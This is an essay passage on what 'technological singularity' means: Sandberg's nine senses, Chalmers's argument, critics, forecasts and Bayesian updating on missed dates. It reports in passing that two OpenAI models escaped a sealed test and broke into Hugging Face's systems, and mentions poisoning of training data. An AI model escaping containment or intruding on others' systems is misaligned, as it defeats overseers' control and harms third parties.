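Writers also disagree about which meaning is primary. Yudkowsky takes Vinge's horizon to be the original meaning. Chalmers treats the intelligence explosion as the "core sense". He places it between a loose sense, in which ever faster change has unpredictable consequences, and a very strict one, in which speed and intelligence become infinite.

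### Nine meanings

Sandberg found nine meanings in the literature. The first column of the table lists his name for each meaning and what its proponents claim. The other two columns show the results of applying the tests from earlier sections to each meaning.

| What is claimed | What would count as its happening | Does stating it require a date? |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change: technology grows exponentially or faster, and the economy and society change with it | Measures of technology keep growing at a steady or rising percentage rate | No, but someone must choose a threshold before any point on the curve counts as an event |
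| Self-improving technology: better technology speeds up the development of more | New tools shorten the time needed to develop the next ones | No |
| Intelligence explosion: smarter systems improve themselves in a strong feedback loop | Machines design better machines until they far surpass people | No, but it needs a time limit counted from the onset |
| Emergence of superintelligence: someone creates an intelligence greater than any human's | A machine or an enhanced person outperforms the best humans at an agreed range of tasks | No |
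| Prediction horizon: rapid change or superhuman minds make the future impossible to foresee | Forecasting methods that used to work stop working for a stated group of people | No, but it needs a stated observer |
| Phase transition: the world shifts to a new form of organisation | Machines or posthumans succeed humanity, or people become parts of a larger organism | No |
| Complexity disaster: growing interconnection raises both payoffs and instability until there is a crisis | A crisis ends the old pattern of growth and a different pattern follows | No, though modellers have fitted dates to it |
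| Inflexion point: growth follows an S-curve, and the singularity is the steepest point | Growth stops speeding up and starts to slow | No, but observers could confirm it only afterwards |
| Infinite progress: the rate of progress in some field reaches infinity in a finite time | No measurement could record it | No, though its formula implies one |

Some of these meanings are close to opposites. Change begins to slow down at the inflexion point, whereas an intelligence explosion requires it to keep speeding up. If technology levelled off in 2040, the world would have had a singularity in the first sense but might never have one in the second.

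The list also leaves scope and speed open. Sandberg notes that a singularity might involve one small group or the whole economy, and might unfold on the timescale of computers, hardware development, human lives or history. With nine meanings, two scopes and four timescales, a speaker could mean up to 72 different things, though perhaps only some of the combinations make sense.

Yet none of the nine definitions needs a calendar date. The incomplete ones usually lack something else, such as a threshold, an observer or a time limit that starts from an event.

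Yudkowsky had a separate objection to defining the singularity as the inflexion point, the time when technology develops fastest. He found this definition in an old list of questions and answers by the Extropians, a group of technological optimists. He asked what would make that moment interesting apart from the definition, and argued that a school of thought needs premises and conclusions as well as a definition. Sandberg's paper contains a possible answer. If there is only a finite amount to discover, the steep part of the S-curve would be important by anyone's standards, because it would take us from almost no technology to nearly all the technology there can be in a historically very brief time.

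The phase transition is less clearly defined. Its supporters point to cases in biology, such as single cells combining into organisms, and expect something similar to happen to humanity. Sandberg finds that the transition is undefined without a detailed model of how the parts interact. Two observers could watch the internet grow for a century and still disagree about whether its users had become a larger organism.

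### Whether intelligence is one thing

Even if everyone used "singularity" only to mean an intelligence explosion, critics would still question the word "intelligence". Psychologists find that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and many explain this by a single underlying factor, general intelligence or g. Others regard g as a statistical artefact. Even if g is real in humans, the same abilities may not go together in machines. Deep Blue, for example, beat the world chess champion in 1997 but could do almost nothing else.

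Thorstad lists the psychiatrist Chris Nunn and the philosopher Jesse Prinz among those who doubt that general intelligence is a cogent concept. Chalmers reports that Nunn and two other commentators also thought AI would lack something essential to human intelligence. Nunn thought it would lack culture, the neuroscientist Susan Greenfield understanding, and Heylighen a body. The philosopher Daniel Dennett worried that any measure humans devised would be so human-centred that it would distort what it measured.

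Chalmers has reasonable answers to these four. If intelligence is really understanding, one can replace "intelligence" with "understanding" throughout his argument without changing anything else. Engineers could give a machine a robot body and the company of other intelligent systems, or simulate its surroundings along with its brain, though that would take more computing power. A measure centred on humans would at least capture something humans care about.

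The choice of scale is a harder problem. Chalmers's chain of machines requires each one to be more intelligent than the last by at least a fixed ratio, and he admits that this depends on how one measures intelligence. Suppose successive machines score 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16. On a base-2 logarithmic scale, the same machines score 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, which is steady progress. Even hyperbolic growth becomes a straight line on a suitable scale. If X = 1/(1 − 0.1t), as in the first section's example, then 1 − 1/X rises by exactly 0.1 a year. Chalmers replies that the scale must match our intuitive sense of intelligence well enough for the conclusion to mean what it appears to mean, but intuition is a poor guide to whether one mind is twice as intelligent as another.

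Thorstad grants the concept of general intelligence for the sake of argument, but he does not accept every figure attached to it. He examines the claim that the intelligence of artificial systems grew 33 million times in fifty years. A quantity that doubles every two years grows by that much in fifty years, so the figure looks like a measurement of hardware. He asks for a definition of intelligence that would make so large a number both true and useful to the argument. He suggests one candidate, AI researcher François Chollet's proposal to measure how efficiently a system acquires new skills.

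The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci went further after hearing Chalmers speak in New York. On the website of the IEET, a think tank concerned with emerging technology, he complained that Chalmers "consistently refused to define" AI, AI+ and AI++. He considered this a grave fault in a philosophy talk, since philosophers cannot analyse an argument without knowing what its terms mean. Chalmers's published paper does define all three, but Pigliucci's complaint still has some force against the third definition, under which AI++ is as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. The gap between a person and a mouse is clearly large, but someone would have to measure it to say when a machine is equally far above us.

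### Writers who dropped the word

Bostrom, one of the word's most prominent users, stopped using it for the sake of clarity in *Superintelligence* (2014). He wrote that people had used it "confusedly in many disparate senses" and that it had acquired an almost millenarian aura of technological utopia. Most of its meanings were irrelevant to his argument, but he kept the part that interested him, the possibility of an intelligence explosion and of machine superintelligence in particular. He also thought the case for taking that possibility seriously did not depend on fitting a curve to past economic growth.

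Others wanted to drop the word for similar reasons. In *Against The Singularity*, Tyler calls the terminology "ridiculous" and overloaded with contradictory meanings. AISafety.info, an introductory website on AI safety, reports that writers used the term inconsistently and that AI alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, no longer use it much.

Newer terms separate questions that "singularity" combined. A "hard takeoff" is a sudden transition to superintelligence by any process, and a "soft takeoff" is a gradual one. Yudkowsky, for example, now thinks that ordinary improvements made by humans might produce a large enough jump before any machine begins to improve itself, which would be a hard takeoff without an intelligence explosion.

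But AISafety.info also warns that the replacement terms have overlapping and sometimes changing meanings. The AI researcher Paul Christiano predicts a "slow takeoff", but by "slow" he means only that the change builds up smoothly. He expects it to end in hyperbolic growth and considers an intelligence explosion very likely. A newcomer could misunderstand "slow takeoff" as badly as others have misunderstood "singularity".

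People outside alignment research also still use the old word. Erden (2025), in *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity*, uses it for an AI-driven acceleration of technology, which he wants to turn from speculation into a grounded prospect. Grba (2026), a critic of such speculation, lists it with artificial general intelligence and superintelligence among the things people predict. The heads of AI companies who disagreed in 2026 about whether the singularity had begun also used the word.

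Bostrom's decision is good evidence that the word is a poor label. But he wrote a book about one of its meanings, so his decision is not evidence that the word has no coherent idea behind it.

### Separate claims under one name

A word can have several meanings, each of them clear. In 1950 "billion" meant a thousand million in the United States and a million million in Britain. Both meanings were exact, so a reader only needed to know which one the writer intended.

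Ambiguity is a problem when someone uses evidence for one meaning to draw a conclusion about another. A graph of falling chip prices is evidence of accelerating change, but we can infer little from it about whether machines can design better machines, and even less about whether people could understand the results. Many popular arguments for the singularity contain this mistake, and so do some arguments against it, such as the claim that slow economic growth proves superintelligence is impossible.

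The variety of meanings therefore does not show that every meaning is incoherent, though some may be. In *The Singularity Controversy, Part I*, a report for policymakers, Eden (2016) concedes that some "singularities" are implausible or incoherent, and singles out the malevolent robots of film and television as unscientific.

In *Singularity Hypotheses*, a 2012 collection of essays, Eden, Moor and colleagues began with these doubts. They observed that writers disagreed about whether the singularity was an event or a period, and whether it would bring machine intelligence or enhanced humans. To make the idea coherent and falsifiable, they put fifteen questions to economists, computer scientists, philosophers and others, including what exactly the hypothesis claims and how anyone could refute or corroborate it. They concluded that all the accounts share two features found together nowhere else: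 acceleration in some quantity, and a discontinuity or turning point in human history.

As Thorstad sets out this scheme, a singularity hypothesis has to specify a quantity, claim that its growth will accelerate, and claim that the acceleration will lead to a break in human history. These three requirements are useful for examining what the main writers claim.

Kurzweil answers the first two questions better than anyone. His quantity is the number of calculations per second that a fixed sum of money buys, and in 2005 he gave a formula for its double exponential growth. He called the break a "rupture in the fabric of human history". The threshold he chose to link the curve to the rupture is his weak point.

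In Good's version, the quantity is machine intelligence. The acceleration and the break fit together well because the same process produces both, but nobody knows how to measure machine intelligence.

Vinge describes the break, at which people must discard their old models of the world, much more clearly than he describes what grows. He based his forecast on computer hardware, but he thought that speed alone could not make a mind strongly superhuman, so the difference that mattered most to him was not in any quantity he named.

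Each of the three theories has a different gap, and a later writer could fill any one without changing the other two. Critics can also reject one part and keep the rest. The physicist Eric Chaisson accepts that change is accelerating and that superintelligence is coming, but argues that on a cosmic scale this step will be no more important than earlier increases in complexity. He and Kurzweil disagree about something definite, which would be impossible if the idea had no content.

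The scheme does not cover everything people have called a singularity. Sandberg describes a simple model, taken from Yudkowsky, in which nothing accelerates. Machines start at zero on some scale of ability and gain one point a year, while all humans score between 95 and 105. The machines look hopeless for 95 years, then overtake everyone over the next ten. People who had noticed only the last part would think progress had suddenly taken off. Because progress was linear throughout, this arrival of superintelligence would not be a singularity on the test of Eden and colleagues.

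Eden later added superintelligence as a third common feature, which the 2012 definition had treated as implied. He also distinguished two scenarios that the word covers, one in which machines become superintelligent and one in which enhanced humans do. He considered the first potentially among the greatest threats to human existence and the second its most magnificent transcendence, and he blamed "endless confusion" on using one word for both.

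Eden claims that the three features describe all careful accounts of a singularity "occurring by the mid-21st century". That date limits which accounts he considered, but none of the features depends on it, so an account that put superintelligence in 2300 could have all three.

So many theories share the scheme's form, but each author has to fill in the details before there is a claim to test. The plural "hypotheses" in the title of the 2012 collection is therefore fairly accurate.

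### Chalmers's argument without intelligence

Chalmers restates his argument for readers who have doubts about intelligence, using two capacities, G and H, in its place. G is the ability that amplifies itself from one system to the next, such as programming. H is an ability that people care about for its own sake, such as doing science.

For any system x, let G′(x) be the highest level of G in any system that x could create. The argument needs people to be able to create something better than themselves at G. It also needs the following to hold for the systems that come after:

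if G(a) > G(b), then G′(a)/G′(b) ≥ G(a)/G(b)

In words, a system that is 20% better at programming than another can create programmers at least 20% better than the best the other can create. Suppose people score 1 and can build a machine that scores 1.2. That machine is 1.2 times as good as its makers, so it can build one that scores at least 1.2 × 1.2, or 1.44. After 26 generations the score passes 100.

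An explosion in programming ability matters to most people only if it brings something else with it. Chalmers adds a second condition, that for any level of another ability H, some level of programming ability G is high enough to guarantee it. This condition can hold even if the link is quite weak. If scientific ability grew only as the square root of programming ability, a hundredfold gain in science would need a ten-thousandfold gain in programming, which takes 51 generations instead of 26. But if science also depended on slow experiments, so that no programmer could ever raise it above three times the human level, the condition would fail even as programming ability exploded. Chalmers calls this a correlation obstacle and considers it an open question how many abilities would run into one.

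The link can also be indirect. Better designers might be better at designing happy systems, even though there is no particular reason to expect the designers themselves to be happier. Happiness could then explode among the systems they made.

Pigliucci mocked an early version of this reply as an appeal to "an unspecified quantity", connected to unspecified abilities by an unspecified function. Until someone names a capacity and shows that it amplifies itself, Chalmers has shown only what would follow if one existed. But he leaves G unspecified so that the argument applies to any capacity that meets the conditions, and rejecting one candidate does not rule out the others. Even Thorstad, who thinks the singularity hypothesis is false, allows that this kind of reformulation may be possible.

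The restatement still has the problem of scale, because its first condition compares ratios and could fail if someone measured G logarithmically. However, a specific ability is easier to measure in natural units than intelligence is. For example, one could count how many programming jobs of a set difficulty a system completes in an hour. Doubling that count has a clear meaning, whereas nobody can say what twice as much intelligence would be. The resulting claim is narrower, because it covers only the abilities the researcher has chosen to count.

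### The complaint about infinity

In Gizmodo's *Is it time to give up on the singularity*, the novelist Ramez Naam argued that people should stop using the word unless they are talking about things going to infinity, because "it means a divide by zero". Tyler made the related complaint in *The Singularity is Nonsense* that exponential curves have no singularities.

Tyler is right about the curves, and Kurzweil agrees with him, but his objection applies to almost no one who accepts the idea of a singularity. Only one of Sandberg's nine meanings involves infinity, and he found that "few, if any" writers think it plausible. The one possible exception he names is the physicist Frank Tipler, who proposed that if the universe eventually collapses, it will contain infinite information at its final moment. Beings inside it would never experience reaching that moment, and nothing would come after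 it, so Tipler's singularity has little to do with the future of technology.

The word has long had uses beyond the mathematical one of dividing by zero. Eden and colleagues think that writers on technology took it mainly from black holes, because of the event horizon and the failure of familiar measurements. Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?* points to an older use by the nineteenth-century physicist James Clerk Maxwell, who wrote of singular points at which a tiny cause decides a large outcome, such as a rock balanced on a mountainside or a spark that sets fire to a forest. At a watershed between two valleys, an imperceptible push determines which valley a traveller descends into, so prediction becomes impossible although nothing is infinite. Transpolitica applies this idea to technology and concludes that people should act before events pass beyond their influence. This use of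 the word answers Naam, but it also adds a tenth meaning.

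## The argument that the expected date gives the idea its influence

People can define a singularity without naming a year, but few would found an institute, raise billions of dollars or change their diet because of an event due in 3000. *When Humans & Machines Merge*, a Rolling Stone profile by Kushner (2009), describes Kurzweil at 61 taking 150 supplement pills a day to live until technology can stop ageing. He will be 97 in 2045, his date for the singularity. If he had calculated 2145 instead, the argument would have had the same form, but he would have had little reason to take the pills.

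Several critics therefore study the singularity as a belief. They ask where it comes from, and what people do because they expect it soon.

### Two camps

Fisher and Severini, political scientists at Georgetown University, ask why people disagree about whether advanced AI will transform society, leaving aside whether its effects would be good or bad. They call those who expect a transformation "transformationalists" and those who doubt it "skeptics". Strong transformationalists such as Kurzweil regard the change as inevitable, and weak ones such as Bostrom regard it as likely. Weak skeptics such as Modis also make long-range forecasts but fit different curves to the past. Strong skeptics doubt that anyone can usefully look so far ahead. The economist Daron Acemoglu, for example, limited his estimate of AI's economic effects to ten years.

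The labels don't fit everyone. Fisher and Severini count Vinge as a strong transformationalist, though he wrote in 1993 that the singularity might not happen at all.

Fisher and Severini trace the disagreement to three questions: whether a machine can be intelligent and whether anyone could tell, how long a stretch of history forecasters should use, and whether innovations will outpace bottlenecks, the obstacles to further innovation. If innovations grow faster, the result is a singularity, and if bottlenecks do, progress stagnates. They hold that science cannot prove an answer to any of these questions, so the dispute depends more on people's views of history than on technical facts.

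The disagreement between Kurzweil and Modis supports them, since both men worked from much the same record of milestones and drew different curves through it. Modis's curve was as much an assumption as Kurzweil's. He once used an S-curve to predict that internet use would level off at about 72%, but about 92% of Americans now use it.

But evidence can tell us more about bottlenecks than Fisher and Severini allow. They cite an estimate that the productivity of research halves about every 13 years, which is a reason to think bottlenecks are the stronger effect. If productivity began to double once machines did the research, sceptics would have to take that seriously whatever their view of history. Their claim is more convincing about distant dates, because a forecaster has to assume that a measured trend will continue for decades.

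Fisher and Severini also accuse Bostrom of rejecting the assumptions of Singularitarians (people who believe in a coming singularity) and then reintroducing them. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom dismissed Vinge's and Kurzweil's arguments about timing and instead used surveys of experts to conclude that human-level machine intelligence would probably arrive by the middle of the century. Fisher and Severini argue that Singularitarian ideas were widespread among AI researchers at the time, so the experts were probably repeating these ideas and the surveys made them look like scientific data.

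They have some evidence that the sample was biased. About 68% of the respondents came from conferences that the pollsters ran, and only 31% of the people invited to the more recent survey replied. Bostrom and his co-author Vincent Müller acknowledged that people who think human-level AI is a serious prospect are more likely to answer questions about when it will arrive. Fisher and Severini do not show how many respondents held Singularitarian views or how far those views moved the average. Still, the surveys are weak independent support for a date. This does limited damage to Bostrom's book, because he used the surveys to show that superintelligence might be near, and his arguments about how it would behave don't depend on them.

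### The comparison with religion

The computer scientist Jaron Lanier told Kushner that the singularity was "a new religion", with a Messiah, heaven on Earth and the end of times. The science fiction writer Ken MacLeod called it "the rapture for nerds". In 2008 Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, compared the writings of Kurzweil and Moravec in detail with ancient Jewish and Christian prophecies of the end of the world. He found in both a flawed present world, a perfect one to come, and new bodies for those who enter it.

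The comparison is most damaging when it explains why the date falls where it does, since a resemblance alone proves little. Lanier added that fanatics "always think that the end of time comes in their own lifetime". Kurzweil has an obvious reason to hope that the singularity happens in his lifetime. His father died of a heart attack in 1970, aged 58, and Kurzweil told Kushner that he planned to use future technology to bring his father back. Kushner reports that colleagues whispered about the convenient timing of 2045.

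The forecasts in earlier sections provide a rough check on Lanier's remark.

| Forecaster | Born | Latest date given or implied | Age in that year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Henry Adams | 1838 | 2025 | 187 |
| Irving John Good | 1916 | 2000 | 84 |
| Ray Solomonoff | 1926 | 2036 | 110 |
| Vernor Vinge | 1944 | 2030 | 86 |
| Ray Kurzweil | 1948 | 2045 | 97 |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | 1979 | 2021 | 42 |

"Always" is too strong, since Adams and Solomonoff chose dates they could hardly have expected to see. Chalmers allowed centuries. The other four, including Vinge and Kurzweil, who did most to make the idea popular, put the event within a long human life. Six people are too few to establish a pattern. A forecaster with no hope of immortality might also prefer dates a few decades away, because trends are of little use for predicting anything later.

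Kurzweil answers that his forecast comes from data on computing. When Kushner asked whether he could be wrong, he said the singularity might come a few years late, but that he couldn't imagine being "significantly off". He also joked about the comparison in his 2005 book by posing with a sandwich board announcing that the singularity was near.

A better reply is that the origin of a belief does not settle whether it is true. Johannes Kepler searched for laws of planetary motion because he believed God had arranged the heavens by geometry, but astronomers accept his laws because the planets follow them. Similarly, someone who longs for eternal life may make a sound argument about machines that design machines, and people who do not share that longing can check each step.

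Motives matter more when the evidence is a person's own judgement. Kurzweil had no measurement showing that a billionfold increase in intelligence was the right threshold for a singularity, so hope could have influenced the threshold he chose and therefore the date. Good's argument for an intelligence explosion doesn't include a comparable choice of a year. The comparison with religion is therefore a better reason to distrust Kurzweil's date than to reject the intelligence explosion.

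### When expectation changes the outcome

Expecting an event can also make it more or less likely. Even a sound bank will fail if enough customers believe it is about to and withdraw their money. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, applies this idea from sociology to AI.

Jedlička argues that social upheaval could come before a technical breakthrough, the reverse of the order writers usually assume, because people may act as if the breakthrough were already under way or certain to arrive. He uses "social singularity" for the point at which these reactions become powerful enough to redirect how people develop, use or govern AI. Protests or slow regulation alone would not meet this definition.

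Expecting the technology could bring it sooner by encouraging competition. Vinge had argued that superintelligence would be so valuable that people would stop at nothing to build it first. Fisher and Severini conclude that if human-level AI does become inevitable, the main reason will be that enough powerful competitors believed it was. This race depends on competitors expecting the technology soon, because companies don't borrow money to compete over something they expect in 2300.

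Expecting a singularity could also slow or stop the technology. Jedlička points to hunger strikes against advanced AI, attempts to sabotage models by corrupting their training data, and the American screenwriters who demanded rules on AI in 2023. He imagines society dividing into two blocs, people whose livelihoods depend on the AI industry and people it has displaced. If the displaced bloc won, the prediction of a singularity would have helped to prevent one.

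Jedlička doesn't explain how to measure whether a reaction is powerful enough to count as a social singularity, so observers could disagree about whether one had occurred. His historical examples are also mixed. The Luddites, English textile workers who smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, had little lasting effect on the spread of machines. But his basic point assumes only that governments, investors and workers sometimes act on what they expect.

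Suppose that in 2025 everyone believes whatever date a famous forecaster announces for superintelligence, but people react only to events less than twenty years away. If they react by investing, superintelligence arrives in 2040, and if they do nothing, it arrives in 2050. Either date would prove correct if the forecaster announced it, because a forecast of 2040 would prompt people to invest and a forecast of 2050 would not.

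Now suppose that superintelligence would arrive in 2040 if people did nothing, but that they would respond to a forecast of a near date by passing a ban that delays it until 2060. Any date the forecaster announces will then be wrong. A forecast of 2040 leads to the ban, so superintelligence arrives in 2060, while a forecast of 2060 reassures people, so they pass no ban and it arrives in 2040.

Real people don't all believe one forecaster or react so neatly, but anyone who publishes a date should say how they assume people will react to it. In Kurzweil's 2005 model, people's expectations could change the resources they devote to computing, but he assumes that these resources grow exponentially at a steady rate whatever people come to believe. Chalmers allows more for reactions, because his conclusion holds only "barring defeaters" and a ban is a defeater. His qualification doesn't cover a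 rush of investment that brings the event forward.

### Institutes, summits and a university

The history of the organisations named after the singularity shows that expecting one can give people a reason to hasten it or to want more time before it arrives. The word "Singularitarian" dates from 1991 and first meant someone who believed in the concept, but later came to mean an activist who tries to bring a singularity about. Yudkowsky, one of these activists, co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000, hoping to speed up the arrival of a benevolent superintelligence. Within eight months he had begun to worry that a highly intelligent machine would not automatically be benevolent, and he turned to the problem of making one safe. He still expected superintelligence, but now had a reason to want more time.

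From 2006 the institute ran the Singularity Summit, a yearly conference that Kurzweil helped to launch. Kushner describes him as its host and says the conference drew leaders from places such as Google and MIT. Kurzweil also founded Singularity University with the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis. It opened in 2009 at a NASA research centre in Silicon Valley and aimed to prepare leaders for accelerating change. It was not accredited and mainly offered short courses.

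So two organisations with nearly the same name promoted different versions of the idea. The institute worried about an intelligence explosion, and the university taught accelerating change. In December 2012 the university acquired the summit, and the institute agreed to change its name. It became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in January 2013. Its director, Luke Muehlhauser, said the change was meant to avoid confusion between the two brands. Many AI safety researchers have dropped the word "singularity" because its meaning is unclear, but the institute did not give that as its reason.

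The institute is also a partial exception to the claim that only a near date motivates people. If it takes fifty years to learn how to make a superintelligence safe, someone who expects one in sixty years already has reason to start. The urgency depends on how the time left compares with the time the work will take. A course for today's executives is harder to justify if the changes it describes are sixty years away.

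### What company leaders mean by the word

In June 2025 Altman wrote in *The Gentle Singularity*, "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." He did not define either term. Kahn (2025), in *Past the event horizon?*, reported the remark as meaning the horizon "at which AI begins to improve itself". Altman's essay is more cautious, describing people using AI to speed up AI research. He calls this a "larval version of recursive self-improvement" and distinguishes it from a system rewriting its own code without human help.

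Some of the essay's other predictions are easier to check. Altman expected 2026 to bring systems that could "figure out novel insights", and it did. He expected robots that could do real-world tasks to follow, perhaps in 2027.

Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and the AI company xAI, used the word "singularity" repeatedly in 2026. In January he said on Diamandis's *Moonshots* podcast that "we have entered the technological singularity", and compared it to an event horizon because there was no way back. LaPresse (2026) reported the interview alongside news that xAI had closed a $20 billion funding round. Electrek (2026) quotes him calling 2026 "the year of the Singularity", and notes that he had earlier predicted human-level AI for 2025 before moving the date to 2026.

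Later in January, at the World Economic Forum in Davos, Musk said AI might be smarter than any human by the end of the year, and would be by 2027 at the latest. The Star's *Elon Musk says 'singularity' is here* (2026) reflects his optimism in its headline, but his Davos remarks were about the future. According to Fortune (2026), he posted on X at the end of the month that Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, was "just the very early stages of the singularity".

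Altman also said "We are now, like, in the singularity" in an interview on the *Relentless* podcast on 25 July, according to *Sam Altman says we're 'in the singularity' with AI* (Riemer and Peter, 2026). Days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a sealed test and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that Musk wrote "We are in the Singularity" in reply to a post that mentioned the break-in. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) quotes a fuller version, in which Musk adds that AI is already superhuman at many things.

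Brian Jackson of the consultancy Info-Tech Research Group told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the break-in did not show a singularity, because the models had escaped to complete a task people had set and OpenAI could still shut them down. In his view, a singularity would require machines that chose their own goals and could sustain themselves. Neither Good's argument nor Kurzweil's includes this condition.

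By December Altman had changed his wording. On an episode of *The a16z Show* released on 6 December, he said that people in San Francisco were right "that we are on the eve of the singularity" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sam Altman says the singularity is near*). In eighteen months he had said that humanity was past the event horizon, in the singularity and on the eve of it. The first and last statements fit together, because in a black hole the horizon comes before the singularity. His July statement that humanity was in the singularity does not fit with them, unless he meant the word loosely.

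The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, complains that nobody knows what the word means and that Altman's essay never defines it. He also thinks making outlandish claims is part of a chief executive's job. A commercial motive, like a religious one, is a reason not to take someone's word for a claim, but it doesn't show that the claim is false.

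### Whether "it has begun" keeps the older meaning

For Ulam and von Neumann, the singularity was a point beyond which human affairs as we know them could not continue. Altman, however, expects people in the 2030s to go on loving their families, playing games and swimming in lakes. He writes that the singularity happens "bit by bit" along "one smooth curve", which always looks vertical ahead and flat behind. Kelly's objection to Kurzweil applies here too, because an exponential looks this way from every point. The curve therefore gives no reason to think that the singularity began in 2025.

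Vinge's version of the singularity requires superhuman intelligence. When Musk said in January that the singularity had started, he still expected machines smarter than any human to arrive later. His comparison with an event horizon reconciles the two statements, but it makes the first a prediction that no war, ban or technical obstacle will now prevent superintelligence. But Altman said in December that AI companies would need common limits on how fast and how far AI improves itself, which makes sense only if people can still hold it back.

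Altman's reason for wanting limits is close to Vinge's original concern. Sanders (2026) reports in *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near* that Altman wants to restrict how much more intelligent than people AI can become, so that "we can still understand and make good predictions about the future". In Vinge's terms, he is proposing to stop short of the prediction horizon. He doubts that the limit needs to be permanent, because he thinks people will get smarter too. Moravec had similarly told Vinge that he intended to ride the curve. Altman's position is also a small example of Jedlička's argument, since he calls himself an accelerationist but now favours restraint because he expects the singularity soon.

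The claim "It has begun" fits an intelligence explosion best, because an explosion has a starting point. In his essay, Altman imagines AI doing a decade's worth of research in a year or a month. That is close to how Chan and colleagues define an intelligence explosion, though by their reckoning one had not started by September 2026.

Even in this sense, saying that the singularity has begun is partly a forecast. A midwife who says that labour has begun expects a birth within a day or two, and if none follows, she concludes that it was a false alarm. People who say that the singularity has begun rarely say how soon the rest will follow. Sanders reports that Altman would not make a confident prediction even about 2029. A company leader who sets no time limit can keep the urgency of a near date without giving critics a year in which to check the claim.

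## What a missed date would and would not show

Earlier writers were more willing than today's company leaders to name a year, and several of those years have passed. Kurzweil's dates are still in the future, so for now other people's failed forecasts are the best guide to what it would mean if 2045 passed without a singularity.

### The record of dated forecasts

Henry Adams gave two dates for when thought would reach its limit, 1921 and 2025, and missed both. In *The Rule of Phase Applied to History* (1909), he divided the history of thought into phases, each lasting the square root of the previous phase's length in years. He dated the mechanical phase from 1600 to 1900, which is 300 years. An electric phase would then last about seventeen and a half years and an "ethereal" phase about four, ending in 1921. His fallback date of 2025 assumed that the mechanical phase lasted until 2000, so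 that the next two would take 20 years and about four and a half. Adams called the effect on the last phase negligible, and its length does barely change, but the end date moves by about a century.

Good's deadline was the end of the twentieth century. In 1970 he sketched a more specific timeline, with the machine arriving in 1993 or 1994.

Vinge's 1993 essay contains two deadlines. In the abstract, he predicts that people will have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, by 2023. In the main text, he gives a range of 2005 to 2030. In *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen* (2007), Vinge still considered the singularity the most likely non-catastrophic outcome for the near future. His range has four years left, and people still disagree about whether he will be right. In *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (2026), Smith mentions Vinge's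 range and notes that Ramez Naam argued on the same blog in September that no explosion is imminent.

Yudkowsky originally attached a date to his four-year series of doublings. In a passage quoted in *Eliezer S Yudkowsky and Singularity*, he arrived at 2021 from the computing speeds of the time, their doubling time and an estimate of the brain's processing power. He added that he would like to do it sooner, and at one point had a "target date" of 2005, which he distinguished from a projection. He later asked readers to treat anything he had written up to 2001 as the work of a different person.

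In December 2021, the last month of his old forecast, Yudkowsky published *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, which argues against forecasts of this kind. Hans Moravec had predicted strong AI for 2010 from the growth of computing power. Yudkowsky replies that the timing depends on three factors, and that forecasters can extrapolate only one of them, the supply of computing power, from a graph. Another is how fast people learn about cognition and algorithms. Ignorance of either of the two factors that can't be extrapolated is enough to invalidate the date.

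The table gives the forecasters' own words. It includes a forecast from Bostrom's *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), which he first wrote in 1997.

| Forecaster | Year of forecast | Wording | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adams | 1909 | "the limit of its possibilities in the year 1921", or else "about 2025" | Both dates passed |
| Good | 1965 | "within the twentieth century" | Passed |
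| Vinge | 1993 | "I'll be surprised if this event occurs before 2005 or after 2030" | Open |
| Yudkowsky | 1996 | "the numbers match in: 2021" | Passed |
| Bostrom | 1997 | "within the first third of the next century" | Open until about 2033 |
| Kurzweil | 1999 and 2005, repeated since | "I still predict 2029" for human-level AI; "around 2045" for the singularity | Both open |

The most exact date anyone gave, von Foerster's 13 November 2026 for world population, has also gone by.

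A failed forecast is evidence about the person who made it. In *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, Ben Garfinkel argues that Yudkowsky's early predictions suggest a bias towards drama and overconfidence, though he admits to cherry-picking the examples. One commenter replied that "a mixed track record is the price of entry" for anyone breaking new ground. Garfinkel accepts that Yudkowsky is an innovative thinker, but doesn't think this makes his probabilities especially reliable. Readers have to trust a forecaster to adopt his number, but they can check the argument for an intelligence explosion without trusting him.

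### How much belief should change

Good was a Bayesian statistician, so he treated a belief as a probability to revise as evidence came in. Gizmodo recounts that he eventually raised his probability that God exists from zero to 0.1, because no evidence can change a probability of zero. We can use the same method to work out how belief in the singularity should change if 2045 passes without one.

Let p be the belief beforehand, and m the chance that nothing happens by 2045 if the claim is true. If the claim is false, assume that nothing happens. The belief afterwards is:

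p × m / (p × m + 1 − p)

As an illustration, suppose someone gives a 50% chance to the idea that a singularity will come between 2005 and 2105, with every year equally likely. If none has come by 2045, forty of the hundred years will have passed, so m is 0.6 and their belief falls to 0.3/0.8, or about 38%.

If a timetable gives 95% odds of arrival by 2045, m is 0.05, and a miss lowers belief to 0.025/0.525, or about 5%. Kurzweil has not stated odds of 95%, but he told Kushner he couldn't imagine being significantly off.

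The uneventful year multiplies the odds on the idea by 0.6 and the odds on the timetable by 0.05 from any starting probability, not just 50%. Someone who starts at 80% for each ends at 71% for the idea and 17% for the timetable.

| Claim | Chance of nothing by 2045 if the claim is true | Belief before | Belief after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% odds by 2045 | 5% | 50% | 5% |
| Some time from 2005 to 2105 | 60% | 50% | 38% |
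| Some time from 2005 to 3005 | 96% | 50% | 49% |
| One day, with no limit | Effectively 100% | 50% | 50% |

A missed date also counts for less if the forecaster was less sure of it. Good said only that his machine was more likely than not to be built in the twentieth century. If he meant a 55% chance, someone who had been 50% confident in his forecast would be 31% confident after the century ended without the machine.

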